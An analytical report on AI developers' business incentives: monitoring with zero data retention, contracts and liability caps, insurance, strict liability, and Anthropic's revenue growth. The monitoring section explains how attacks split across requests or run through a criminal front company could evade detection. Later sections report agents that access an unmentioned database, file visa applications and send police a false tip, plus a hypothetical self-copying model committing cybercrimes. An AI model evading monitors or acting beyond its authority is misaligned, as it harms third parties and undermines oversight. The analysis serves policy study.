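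3. An automated system reads a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons.
4. If it finds a worrying pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which the bank's security team can feed into the software it already uses for other alerts.

The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the original conversations in its own storage. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the bank pays its cloud provider for the storage. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves that provider's systems.

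OpenAI's system stores less. According to Convective's summary of the technical guide, it saves a prompt and response only if a classifier refers them for closer review or a sampling policy selects them. It encrypts the record and writes it to the customer's own storage for 30 days, during which the customer must not delete it. OpenAI keeps an index of where records are stored. Automated systems can then compare records, and if they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert while OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

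OpenAI also offers a version in which it stores the encrypted content and the customer holds the key. It can require this version for particular customers and models by notifying those customers in writing.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's cloud storage, or OpenAI's servers |
| Who can hold the key | The customer | The customer |
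| What the system can compare | A rolling window of traffic | Requests that a classifier or sampling has selected |
| What the alert contains | A description of the case, without prompts or responses | Full details for the customer; category and severity for OpenAI |
| Who reviews flagged content | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |

Storing less is better for privacy, but monitoring could then miss an attack carefully split across several requests. Suppose an attacker sends five requests that the classifier finds harmless, and OpenAI's sampling saves one in ten of such requests. The system would then have two or more of the five to compare only about 8% of the time. The actual sampling rate could be higher, and a cautious classifier would refer some of the five anyway. Even so, a system that can look back over all recent traffic has a better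 chance of recognizing that the requests belong to one attack.

OpenAI's staff learn something from every alert, whereas Anthropic announced that flags go directly to the customer and didn't say whether it receives even their category. In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic had also agreed to let customers hold the case.

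Neither arrangement is zero retention in the ordinary sense, because a copy exists for weeks. Popular AI made this objection to Anthropic's plan, and The Stack pointed out that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. Moving the copy away from the developer solves most of the problem if the bank fears a leak or a curious employee there. The bank is no better off if it fears having any extra copy that a hacker could steal or a court could demand, and it now has to protect that copy itself.

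The bank also has to trust that only software reads its data. Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible and that verification is the hard part. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, proposes technical guarantees to supplement the company's promises. One is confidential computing, which uses special processors to keep data hidden even from the people who run the machine. Another is remote attestation, in which a server gives cryptographic evidence of exactly which program it is running. The bank could then release its key only to a program it has approved. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A developer has to update its detection program often to keep up with attackers, and the bank will not yet have approved the new version.

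### When the developer's staff cannot read a flag

Automated monitoring makes mistakes, so someone has to check what it flags. Anthropic says a human reviewer still helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under the new design, the reviewer works for the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself.

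For some threats, the customer is a better reviewer than Anthropic. If a thief steals a bank employee's login, the bank is the victim and wants to know at once. Its staff can also check with the employee, which a reviewer at Anthropic could not easily do. Similarly, if a drug company's toxicology questions trigger an alert, its own scientists can quickly tell whether the questions belong to a real project.

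An employee who misuses the bank's account is a harder case. If the employee is stealing from the bank, the bank will investigate eagerly. If the target is somebody else, the bank may prefer to fire the employee quietly, which leaves a would-be attacker free to try again elsewhere. The employee might even work on the security team. Members of that team have good reasons to ask about hacking, so colleagues may dismiss alerts about those questions, and some members can read the alerts themselves.

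The design is weakest when the customer itself is malicious. A criminal group could set up a small software company and get approval to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. If the monitoring then detected an attack, the alert would go to the attackers. They would learn roughly what had been detected, which could help them avoid detection next time. Anthropic can presumably still block such a customer for requests that its classifiers catch individually, but catching those never required stored data.

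OpenAI could cut off the same group after seeing the alert's category and severity, but it would have little evidence. A severe hacking alert looks much the same whether it comes from criminals or from a security firm testing a client's defences. OpenAI lets customers share their records if they want to appeal. An honest firm will usually have good reason to do so, and OpenAI could treat a refusal as a bad sign, although a law firm might refuse because the records are confidential.

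OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention on particular models from a particular customer if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under this policy, which its documentation calls "Safety Retention", its staff may read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which gives a criminal time to stop or leave. Still, a customer who leaves loses access to the model, and an honest customer whose account was stolen would probably welcome the investigation.

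Both developers reduce all these dangers by vetting customers and reserving their most private arrangements for those they consider eligible. A well-known bank, for example, is unlikely to be a front for criminals. Products built on a model are riskier because their users may be unknown to both the developer and the company selling the product, which is a good reason for Anthropic to have limited most interim zero retention to customers' internal use.

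Even if every customer is honest, the developer learns less. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the stored information to train its models or classifiers. Suppose an attacker finds a new way to disguise requests and tries it through stolen logins at ten banks. Each bank may see one odd case and close it. A reviewer at Anthropic who saw all ten cases could have recognised the method and improved the classifier for everybody.

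The same applies to misaligned agents. Anthropic's system can flag an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into a database its user never mentioned. The bank will want to stop it. But the developer needs the details to find out why the model did this and whether it might do so elsewhere. Sending them takes the bank time and exposes confidential data, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Some banks will share the details anyway, especially if they want a fix, but many probably won't.

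### A weaker safeguard or a better one

Whether customers made AI less safe in this dispute depends partly on what the outcome is compared with. Compared with the June rule, they removed a safeguard, because Anthropic's staff can no longer read what the monitoring flags at these companies. But before June, zero-retention customers had no monitoring across requests, and those who adopt either new system now accept some.

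The period between the announcement and the beta supports the less flattering view. Anthropic had said in June that models as capable as Fable 5 needed monitoring across requests. Yet from September it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors without that monitoring, and most of them had to wait about twelve weeks for the replacement. The extra danger was probably small, since these companies were vetted and the ordinary classifiers still checked every request. But vetting a company does little to prevent the theft of its logins, which Anthropic had given as one of its reasons for storing data.

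A better argument for the customers' influence is that a safeguard doesn't work if the customers it is meant to cover refuse to use it. Under the June rule, a hospital that could not accept retention could go on using an older Claude model with no monitoring across requests, or buy from a competitor. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may bring such customers under monitoring. One professional-services firm that Anthropic quotes says it can now use AI in sensitive areas of its business where it previously could not. Bringing in these customers also means a more capable model is used in more places, which adds some risk that the monitoring has to offset.

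The customers' security staff also improved the design. They already watch for dishonest employees and know what normal work looks like in their companies. Wells Fargo says it keeps custody of its data while Anthropic runs the misuse detection.

Still, customers mainly wanted privacy, and the monitoring came from the developers. If Anthropic had given its zero-retention customers what they were used to, Fable 5 would have launched with no monitoring across their requests, and probably few of them would have asked for any. They negotiated because Anthropic had imposed an unpopular rule, at some risk to its sales. A developer less worried about misuse might never have started the negotiation.

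Competition had a similarly mixed effect. OpenAI advertised that it would not copy Anthropic's stricter rule. This was closer to the corner-cutting that Askell and colleagues feared than to Anthropic's "race to the top". But OpenAI accepted Anthropic's argument that some threats are visible only across multiple requests, and it built its own way of looking for them instead of offering plain zero retention. The two companies' systems ended up more alike than their summer announcements suggested.

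The exception for images of child abuse suggests a way to end this competition. Businesses that would never let a developer's staff read their prompts accept that staff may review these images. US law requires developers to report the material, so no American rival can win customers by promising to ignore it. A legal duty to investigate strong signs of biological weapons work, for example, could likewise keep developers from losing customers over human review. The duty would need a careful definition, because legitimate biological research makes false alarms far more common than they are with illegal images.

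Neither company's announcement gives figures for how well the automated systems work without the developer's reviewers. Customers' added privacy poses little risk to the public if the systems catch almost everything, but much more if they miss half of all divided attacks or if customers ignore most of the alerts. Each developer could publish the number of alerts, the share that customers confirmed and the results of staged attacks without revealing anyone's prompts.

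### Open-weight models

A bank that dislikes every supplier's terms can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available for anyone to run, and install it on its own computers. No prompt has to leave the bank, so it needs no promise about retention or keys, and no developer can monitor how it uses the model. The bank can still keep its own activity logs, but it decides whether to read them.

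There is little public evidence of how many customers moved to open-weight models because of Anthropic's rule. Most had easier options, such as an older Claude model or one of OpenAI's. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, and the bank would have to add its own filters. But the possibility that customers will switch limits what developers can ask of them.

Suppose 100 companies with equal amounts of serious misuse want a capable model. A strict rule that lets the developer's staff read flagged content catches 80% of the misuse among companies that accept it, but 40 companies refuse and run open-weight models instead. A milder, fully automated rule catches 60%, and only 10 companies refuse. The strict rule catches 48% of all serious misuse across the 100 companies, and the milder rule catches 54%. If only 20 companies refused the strict rule, it would catch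 64% and be the better choice.

This example probably overstates the harm when a respectable company leaves. A criminal who steals a bank's login to Fable 5 gains abilities that may not be available elsewhere, but breaking into the bank's open-weight model would give almost nothing to a criminal who could have downloaded the same model anyway. So the bank's move ends the monitoring, but it also removes a login that the monitoring was there to protect.

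The loss is greater for misaligned agents. An agent built on an open-weight model can damage the bank or attack another company just as one built on Claude can, but no outside system will flag it. The model's developer may not hear about the failure unless the bank reports it. Over time, the bank's decision also moves money and engineering effort away from developers that monitor their models.

Even strict monitoring doesn't detect criminals who use open-weight models from the start. As these models become more capable, monitoring at companies like Anthropic covers a smaller share of the dangerous uses of AI, and customers who object to being monitored can leave more easily.

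## Contracts, liability caps and insurance

When a bank buys a model from a developer and its refund agent goes wrong, almost all of the loss stays with the bank under developers' standard contracts. The bank has nobody to claim against if it runs an open-weight model instead.

### What developers promise in writing

A warranty is a promise about a product that lets the buyer claim money if the promise proves false. In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company warrants only that it has the authority to sign the agreement and that doing so won't break its corporate rules. It supplies Claude "as is" and does not promise accurate answers or uninterrupted service. The customer must decide when a person should check an answer, and must warn its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them.

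OpenAI went a little further in its 2025 business agreement, which warranted that its services would match their documentation in all important respects. If the documentation said that a model could read images and it couldn't, the customer would have a claim. But OpenAI did not guarantee accurate answers, or even that it would correct defects. The agreement still included this disclaimer when ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, checked it in July 2026. Google Cloud, which sells Google's models to businesses, also disclaims every warranty it legally can, according to ConductAtlas's summary of its October terms.

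Developers are especially careful to avoid responsibility for what agents do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for whatever their agents do and require users to supervise them appropriately. ConductAtlas reports that in October Google Cloud extended its ban on "high-risk activities" to cover AI agents explicitly.

Good judgement is hard to guarantee in a contract, but developers could promise that a new version of a model will do no worse on a customer's own test. A bank, for example, could keep 1,000 old disputes as a private test and ask for part of its fees back if a new version made more mistakes on them than the previous one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers anything like this in its standard terms. A large bank may be able to negotiate it privately, but a small firm probably can't.

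Uptime is easier to measure, and Google Cloud's terms provide for credits when a service misses its target. Such credits are usually a discount on the bill and bear little relation to the customer's losses. If the bank paid $170,000 a month and got a 10% credit, it would receive $17,000 even if the outage had cost it millions. Under its standard terms, Anthropic owes nothing for losses caused by suspending a customer's access.

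Customers get the least protection on products that are still in testing. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, and Google Cloud accepts at most $25,000 in liability for pre-release products and offers no uptime commitment or indemnity for them. Developers also know the least about these products' faults, so a customer that tries a new kind of agent early carries nearly all the risk.

### Why copyright is different

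All three companies do give one valuable guarantee. If someone sues a paying customer for copyright infringement over a model's output, the developer will generally defend the customer and pay any damages. Anthropic also covers claims about its training data, and its liability cap does not apply. OpenAI covers outputs for its API and enterprise customers, also without a cap under the 2025 agreement. Google Cloud covers both training data and outputs, and its April list of covered products included the generally available versions of its Gemini models (Google Cloud, 2026).

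The developers exclude cases where the customer contributed to the problem. OpenAI won't pay if the customer ignored or switched off its filters and safety features, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Google excludes free use and anything the customer does with an output after the copyright owner has complained, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. These conditions give customers a reason to leave safeguards on.

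Customers want this guarantee against copyright claims because copyright owners can sue them, and because the developer chose the training data, which customers can't inspect. A novelist has no part in the sale of an AI system to a bank, but the novelist's right to sue gives the bank a reason to care about the harm and demand protection, and the developer then bears the cost. A hospital whose computers go down in an attack planned with the same model would probably have no claim against the bank, so the bank has no reason to ask for a similar promise about hacking.

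A customer can also indemnify the developer. If a bank employee broke Anthropic's usage policy by using Claude to attack that hospital, and the hospital sued Anthropic, the bank would generally have to pay. Anthropic's cap does not limit this obligation either. The bank therefore has a strong reason to watch its staff, but Anthropic has less financial reason to stop them.

Most AI suppliers offer customers less than these three companies do. According to March 2025 figures from TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, and Stanford's CodeX centre, 33% of AI suppliers offered an indemnity for intellectual property, and 17% of AI contracts warranted that the product matches its documentation. 88% of the suppliers capped their liability. Many AI suppliers are small companies that build on other firms' models and could not afford unlimited liability.

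### How a cap weakens the incentive

The leading developers' caps are almost identical, although they allow different exceptions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | Service matches its documentation (2025 agreement) | None |
| Copyright claims against the customer | Covered, without a cap | Covered, without a cap | Covered for listed services |
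| Most it pays for other losses | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, except after some security failures and leaks | Excluded |

ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI kept the 12-month cap and the exclusion of indirect losses in its January 2026 agreement. The information about Google Cloud's cap comes from SaaSGuard (2026), an automated review of Google Cloud's terms.

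Suppose the bank pays a developer $2 million a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that the agent causes a $40 million loss. (These figures are invented.) The expected loss is $400,000 a year. But the developer would pay at most $2 million if the loss occurred, so its share of the expected loss is only $20,000, or 5%. The bank bears the other $380,000.

Now suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $50,000 a year on extra testing. This would reduce the expected loss by $200,000, so the testing is worth doing. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $10,000, so liability to the bank does not justify the expense.

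The true share is probably below 5%. To recover anything, the bank would have to show that the developer broke a promise or was otherwise legally at fault, and the developer has promised very little. Much of the loss might also be profits from clients who left the bank, which the standard terms usually exclude. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer could claim lost profits after a breach of confidentiality, but only up to the cap. Only a few things, such as gross negligence, removed the cap. As with audits before the sale, customers get better protection for their data than for an agent's behaviour.

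The cap also depends on the customer's bill, which may have little to do with the possible damage. A clinic that pays $3,000 a year can recover at most $3,000, even if bad advice from its AI system costs it far more. As AI gets cheaper, an agent can do the same work for a smaller fee, which lowers the cap on the developer's liability.

A cap matters less if customers can see how safe the system is. The extra testing would halve the bank's risk, a gain of $190,000 a year. If the bank could tell that the developer had done the testing, it might pay another $100,000 for it, as buyers do in Tsoy's model.

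In that situation, a developer's willingness to accept a higher cap could be evidence that its model is safer. Suppose the bank offers an extra $100,000 a year to any developer that will cover the full $40 million. A developer with a 0.1% annual chance of an accident would expect to pay an extra $38,000 a year and would accept. One with a 1% chance would expect to pay an extra $380,000 and would refuse. The bank would learn which was safer without testing either model. Akerlof suggested that guarantees could help buyers of other products in the same way.

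Developers have good reasons to avoid such promises. A faulty model could harm many customers in the same week. If 500 customers each lost $40 million, a developer with full liability would owe $20 billion, compared with $1 billion under a cap of $2 million per customer. The bank also controls part of the risk, because it sets the largest refund the agent can make. If the developer had to pay for everything, the bank would have less reason to keep that limit at $50. A cap somewhere between one year's fees and the full loss would probably give both sides better incentives, though it is hard to say where.

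With such low caps, the developer's incentive to be reliable has to come mostly from its reputation, and other contract terms weaken that incentive. Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers may never hear what went wrong. Google Cloud lets customers publish benchmark results only if they give enough detail for others to repeat the tests and let Google test the customers' own products in return. The first condition is reasonable, but the second could discourage a software company from publishing.

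### How insurance could restore the signal

The bank could insure the $38 million that the developer's cap leaves uncovered. An insurer would first inspect the agent and its safeguards, then set a price to match the risk, or refuse coverage if the risk was too high. If it added 30% to the expected loss for costs and profit, the policy would cost $494,000 a year with a developer whose agents had a 1% annual chance of an accident, and $247,000 with one whose agents had a 0.5% chance. The lower price would give the bank a good reason to choose the safer developer, even if nobody at the bank could judge how safe a model was.

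Insurers may be able to detect differences in risk between developers that a single customer can't. A bank that expects one serious accident in a century will learn almost nothing from its own record. An insurer that covered 1,000 customers of each of two developers would expect ten claims a year from the riskier developer's customers and five from the safer one's, so the difference would probably be clear within a few years. But developers replace their models faster than that, so the insurer would have to rely heavily on tests, which have the same weaknesses as the bank's pilot.

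The premium has to depend on which developer the bank chooses. If the insurer charged $370,000 regardless, the bank would have less reason to care about safety than if it had no insurance. This may be a common problem with policies that cover the buyer's own losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites research suggesting that extended warranties and similar consumer insurance probably increase harm overall.

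An insurer might also find it easier to change the bank's behaviour than the developer's. It could insist on tighter refund limits and closer monitoring without any change to the model. With a $2 million cap, the developer's own liability insurer faces an expected loss of only $20,000 a year from this customer, so it has little reason to inspect the developer's work. The low cap also gives the developer less reason to check that work itself.

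AIUC, the start-up working with the AICPA on AI assurance, already combines inspection with insurance. A customer learns more from an AIUC certificate than from an ordinary auditor's, provided that AIUC or its partners lose money when a certified agent fails.

### When insurers make companies more careful

Insurance can also make accidents more likely. A bank that knows an insurer will pay for mistaken refunds may cut the staff who check refunds. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers reduce it by monitoring customers, making them pay part of each loss, charging careless ones more, and refusing claims from those who broke the policy's conditions. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Trout examines when these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

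Trout argues that insurance can help only if something has distorted a company's incentives and the insurer can correct the distortion. If the company would already have every reason to be careful without insurance, an insurer could only make things worse.

The case for insurance is therefore weaker for accidents that hurt a company's own customers. In the simplest economic models, those customers know the risks and already pay less for unsafe products. Real markets are more complicated, and Trout finds research pointing in both directions. Companies take too little care when buyers can't see how safe a product is, but fierce competition over safety can lead them to take too much. In some studies, tougher liability also had little or no effect on product safety.

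Business customers fit the simple models better than most consumers do, because they run pilots, employ lawyers and can threaten to take a large account elsewhere. Their demand for evidence of quality weakens the claim that the market has failed and needs insurers to fix it, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare failures that a pilot can't reveal. Trout thinks insurers can help with those failures by backing warranties and certificates, since an insurer that must pay for failures has a reason to check the product honestly.

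Trout expects much more from insurers when accidents hurt outsiders, especially rare accidents that cost over $100 million. One example in the paper is an AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Customers' demand for quality can't help prevent this because no customer is involved.

The law could make the developer pay, but a company can't lose more than it has. A developer with $5 billion in assets has no more to lose from a $500 billion accident than from a $5 billion one. If it had to insure against the larger accident, it would pay for that risk every year in premiums, which it could lower by becoming safer. It won't buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying to cover damages it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Trout cites studies of pollution and oil drilling that found that companies do behave this way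 and that compulsory insurance can help.

Insurers can also resist the pressure to cut corners in a race to release models, because they don't care which of their customers wins. A developer might skip three months of testing to release a model before its rivals, but an insurer that covered all of them would only take on more risk. Trout argues, however, that accurately priced premiums alone would not change how developers race. If releasing first is worth $1 billion and the added risk raises the premium by $10 million, the developer will still skip the testing. The insurer has to do more, such as refusing to cover any model that has not passed certain tests.

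In practice, insurers have often done less than this. Some have undercharged risky customers to gain market share, and others have encouraged customers to complete checklists or hide information that could help someone sue them. Trout doesn't expect good insurance for catastrophic AI risks to appear by itself, because ordinary policies typically exclude such risks. Trout proposes that governments require the largest developers to buy it from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Even this arrangement would not cover losses too large for any insurer to pay.

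Trout works at AIUC, which could benefit from stronger demand for AI insurance, although the company did not fund the paper. The argument against relying on insurance for ordinary product accidents is more persuasive because it limits the case for a product that Trout's employer sells.

### When developers share a reputation

Customers may blame the whole industry for one developer's accident. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, public fear affected companies that had no part in the accident. Trout thinks an AI accident could have a similar effect, and that this gives each developer too little reason to protect the industry's shared reputation.

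Suppose an accident at any one of five developers would frighten customers away and cost the industry $10 billion, split equally between the five. Reducing the chance of an accident at one developer by one percentage point would be worth $100 million to the industry but only $20 million to that developer, so it would not spend $50 million to do it. Each developer therefore has a reason to leave the expense to the others. A developer that caused an accident would normally suffer more than its rivals, which makes the problem smaller than in this example but does not solve it.

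After an accident, business customers who can tell AI developers apart will leave the careless one and perhaps move to a safer rival. If customers can't tell them apart, a frightened board may ban AI agents from every supplier. Better evidence about individual developers would therefore help careful companies keep their customers when another developer has an accident.

Trout suggests that insurers could also organise safety work that benefits everyone. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings, which individual drivers could hardly have arranged themselves. An insurer that covers several AI developers would gain from research that prevents accidents at all of them. But an ordinary insurer pays for damages, not for the industry's lost sales, so it would still undervalue the industry's shared reputation. This is a good argument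 for a mutual insurer, because its owners would suffer those losses. Trout acknowledges that insurers rarely cooperate as well as the car insurers have.

### Strict liability

Contracts and liability caps bind only the companies that sign them. Someone who didn't sign can sue a developer for the full amount of the harm, but often has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone it hurts.

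The main argument for strict liability is that negligence is hard to prove when the evidence lies inside a developer's training process. Suppose a developer's agents cause outsiders $10 million of harm a year, but victims can prove negligence in only one case out of five, so the developer pays $2 million. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year and halves the harm would reduce those payments by only $1 million, so the developer won't buy it. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all $10 million of harm, so the same safeguard would reduce its payments by $5 million and be worth buying.

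The idea gained support in October 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted on their own. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The authorities never processed the applications or investigated the tip, and Anthropic told them about the incidents months later. The incidents also show a limit of strict liability. They caused so little damage that Anthropic would have owed almost nothing, although they were worrying mainly because of what a similar agent might do next time.

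Strict liability would probably change little between developers and their business customers. Anthropic's terms already apply their liability cap to strict product liability wherever the law allows, so a new law would have to override such terms to have much effect. Even then, if Tsoy's model is right, developers would raise their fees to cover the added liability and spend the same amount on safety. The law could do more for people outside the contract, whose losses the fee doesn't reflect.

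Trout thinks insurance works better when victims don't have to prove fault. Insurers sometimes reduce their costs by helping customers dispute blame instead of preventing accidents. If the developer has to pay regardless of fault, its insurer can save money mainly by making accidents rarer or less severe.

Kahn warns, however, that strict liability might not work. Victims would still have to show which system harmed them, which could be difficult if an attacker had used several models. And a developer that could not pay for a disaster would still have too little reason to prevent it, unless the law also required insurance.

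Kahn also worries that the law could discourage developers from releasing open-weight models. A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so it might stop publishing models if it had to pay for any harm they caused. People who think these models are dangerous may welcome this, but a developer earns little from the benefits of a model it gives away, so full liability may lead it to withhold even a model that would do more good than harm.

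Kahn also mentions that AI companies could move into their customers' markets as a consequence, which those customers might dislike. If a developer had to pay for accidents caused by a start-up's careless use of its model, it would want much more control over that use. It might decide that selling refund agents directly to banks was safer than letting the start-up do so. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by dividing liability according to who controlled the cause of the accident. For instance, the developer might pay when the model ignored a clear limit, and the start-up might pay when it had set no limit. But courts would then have to decide who had caused what, which would bring back some of the disputes that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

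## Whether business spending has rewarded safer developers

Contracts and liability put little pressure on developers, so the argument that business demand can make AI safer depends mainly on customers choosing safer suppliers. Anthropic is the obvious company to examine because it sells mostly to businesses, talks about safety more than its rivals do, and has grown very fast. But Claude has also been unusually good at writing code, so the company's growth could be due to usefulness rather than safety, and public data are rarely enough to tell which.

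### Anthropic's growth and its largest customers

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier.

Most of this growth probably came from companies that were already customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which normally means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. If that figure covers roughly the same period as the twelvefold rise, those customers account for about three quarters of current sales. Their increased spending could be a reward for reliability, since a bank that trusts its refund agent will let it handle more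 disputes. It could equally mean that newer models can do more.

A few customers supply much of Anthropic's revenue. In 2025, two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of it (McEachran, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, none supplied more than 10%, but the five largest together supplied about 25%, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Many of the largest customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time (Almazora, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, 2026). Anthropic therefore has good reason to give them what they ask for, which could be a safer agent or a lower price.

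Many other customers could easily pay more for safety. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that those companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic's services in the third quarter. Paying a fifth more for a safer model would raise their costs by less than 0.02%.

### Coding ability, price and the cloud companies

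Coding is the simplest explanation for the growth. 程 reports in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026) that some investors have guessed the two big customers of 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which both help programmers write code. Both also offer models from Anthropic's rivals, so if the guess is right, about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue that year depended on programmers continuing to choose Claude. Customers can also judge code much more easily than safety.

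Large companies outside the software industry may choose in a similar way. Dubach lists the drug company Pfizer and United Airlines among Anthropic's customers and thinks such contracts were decided by a "procurement bake-off", a direct comparison of competing products. A bake-off can reward reliability as well as capability. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reports that in February 2026, people who worked with AI consistently ranked Claude above its rivals for reliability, complex reasoning and nuanced writing. Companies that paid for Claude's quality were therefore probably paying in part for product safety.

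Anthropic was charging a premium during its growth up to the summer of 2026, so low prices don't explain that growth. Price seems to have mattered more afterwards. In September Anthropic cut its standard prices by 20% and its price for rereading text a model has already processed by 60%, according to a research note summarised in CFi.CN's *Anthropic缓存降价拖累增速 企业份额反超OpenAI* (2026). Daily usage in October was 1.5 to 1.8 times the third-quarter level. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to the model they select, Anthropic's share rose from 13.3% to 34.8%.

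Anthropic also released new models in September, so the price cuts don't explain the whole change. But if many customers do switch this quickly for a discount, a developer that raises its prices to pay for extra safety work could lose them just as quickly.

Anthropic's third advantage is that it sells through cloud companies, which accounted for 47% of its sales in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026. A business that already buys computing from Amazon can add Claude to its existing account, which may save it much of the trouble of vetting a new supplier. But the share barely changed while total revenue multiplied, so direct sales must have grown about as fast as sales through the cloud. The cloud companies probably helped Anthropic reach customers, but they probably weren't the main reason those customers kept spending more.

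### What would separate these explanations

A company that offers several models in one menu, such as OpenRouter or GitHub Copilot, could test demand for safety directly. Suppose it found two models with the same price and coding score, and told a random half of its users that one broke its instructions half as often as the other. If those users switched to the safer model and the rest didn't, that would be good evidence that customers value safety. The company could then raise the safer model's price by 5% and see how many stayed.

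Developers could also publish the reasons customers gave for signing, ending or turning down a contract. This evidence would be weaker, because a buyer who left over price may prefer to give a more respectable reason. To be useful, it would also have to include the answers that were unflattering to the developer.

Even good spending data might not show much about whether customers reward safety if the leading suppliers are about equally safe. In the Princeton tests, the three developers' best models differed little in reliability, so the lack of clear evidence that customers reward safety is only weak evidence that they don't care about it.

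### Spending and usage data

The most widely quoted figures on market share come from very different groups of customers and do not agree on who is ahead.

| Source | Customers covered | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp index | US businesses that pay bills through Ramp | Share paying each developer, August 2026 | Anthropic 43.8%, OpenAI 39.8% |
| Ramp model chart | The same platform | Each model's share of AI spending, September | OpenAI's Astra overtook Anthropic's Fable |
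| OpenRouter | Developers and other users, over half of the usage outside the US | Spending in the week of September 7 | OpenAI passed Anthropic for the first time since February 2024 |
| VentureBeat survey | 162 organisations with at least 100 employees | Main platform for running agents, August | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% |

All four results appear in Marshall's report on the VentureBeat survey. Axios reported that Anthropic first passed OpenAI in business customers in April, according to data from Ramp, which handles company cards and bills. But Ramp's index leaves out many large companies that manage their spending elsewhere. It also measures how many businesses pay a developer, so a business that spends $20 a month counts as much as one that spends $2 million. OpenAI can rank above Anthropic in the chart of individual models but below it in Ramp's index, because Fable is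 only one of Anthropic's models.

VentureBeat asked a narrower question, about agent platforms, the software that coordinates a company's agents. A company can use Claude heavily without building on Anthropic's platform. Of the 75 organisations that used OpenAI's platform, 52 made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Another 36 were considering Anthropic's for the coming year, a high number relative to its current users.

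The survey's respondents chose to take part, and the August group had many mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. Microsoft led in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Companies do not rebuild their agent systems every month, so most of these changes in the lead probably come from changes in who answered. Marshall treats the August figures as a snapshot for the same reason.

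None of the four shows why customers chose a supplier, so they are useful mainly for checking stronger claims. If most business customers cared mainly about safety and believed Anthropic was clearly the safest developer, it would be odd for only 18 of 162 organisations to have made it their main supplier for agents, the products whose failures can harm them most.

### The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026

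Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets larger, but Anthropic's growth in dollars fell too, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

Most of the slowdown seems to have come after July. *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* (赵, 2026) describes estimates that monthly growth fell from about 33% in the first seven months of the year to between 3% and 7% in August and September. *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) also concludes that sales barely grew from July to September. Both estimates depend on guesses about July's revenue, which Anthropic has not published separately.

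To explain the slowdown, Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, which would account for a little under half of the $1.4 billion drop in dollar growth. The research note that CFi.CN summarises gives a much higher figure for the September cuts, nearly $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. At that rate, the cuts would have cost $600 million in less than a week, so the note's estimate may reflect October's heavier usage.

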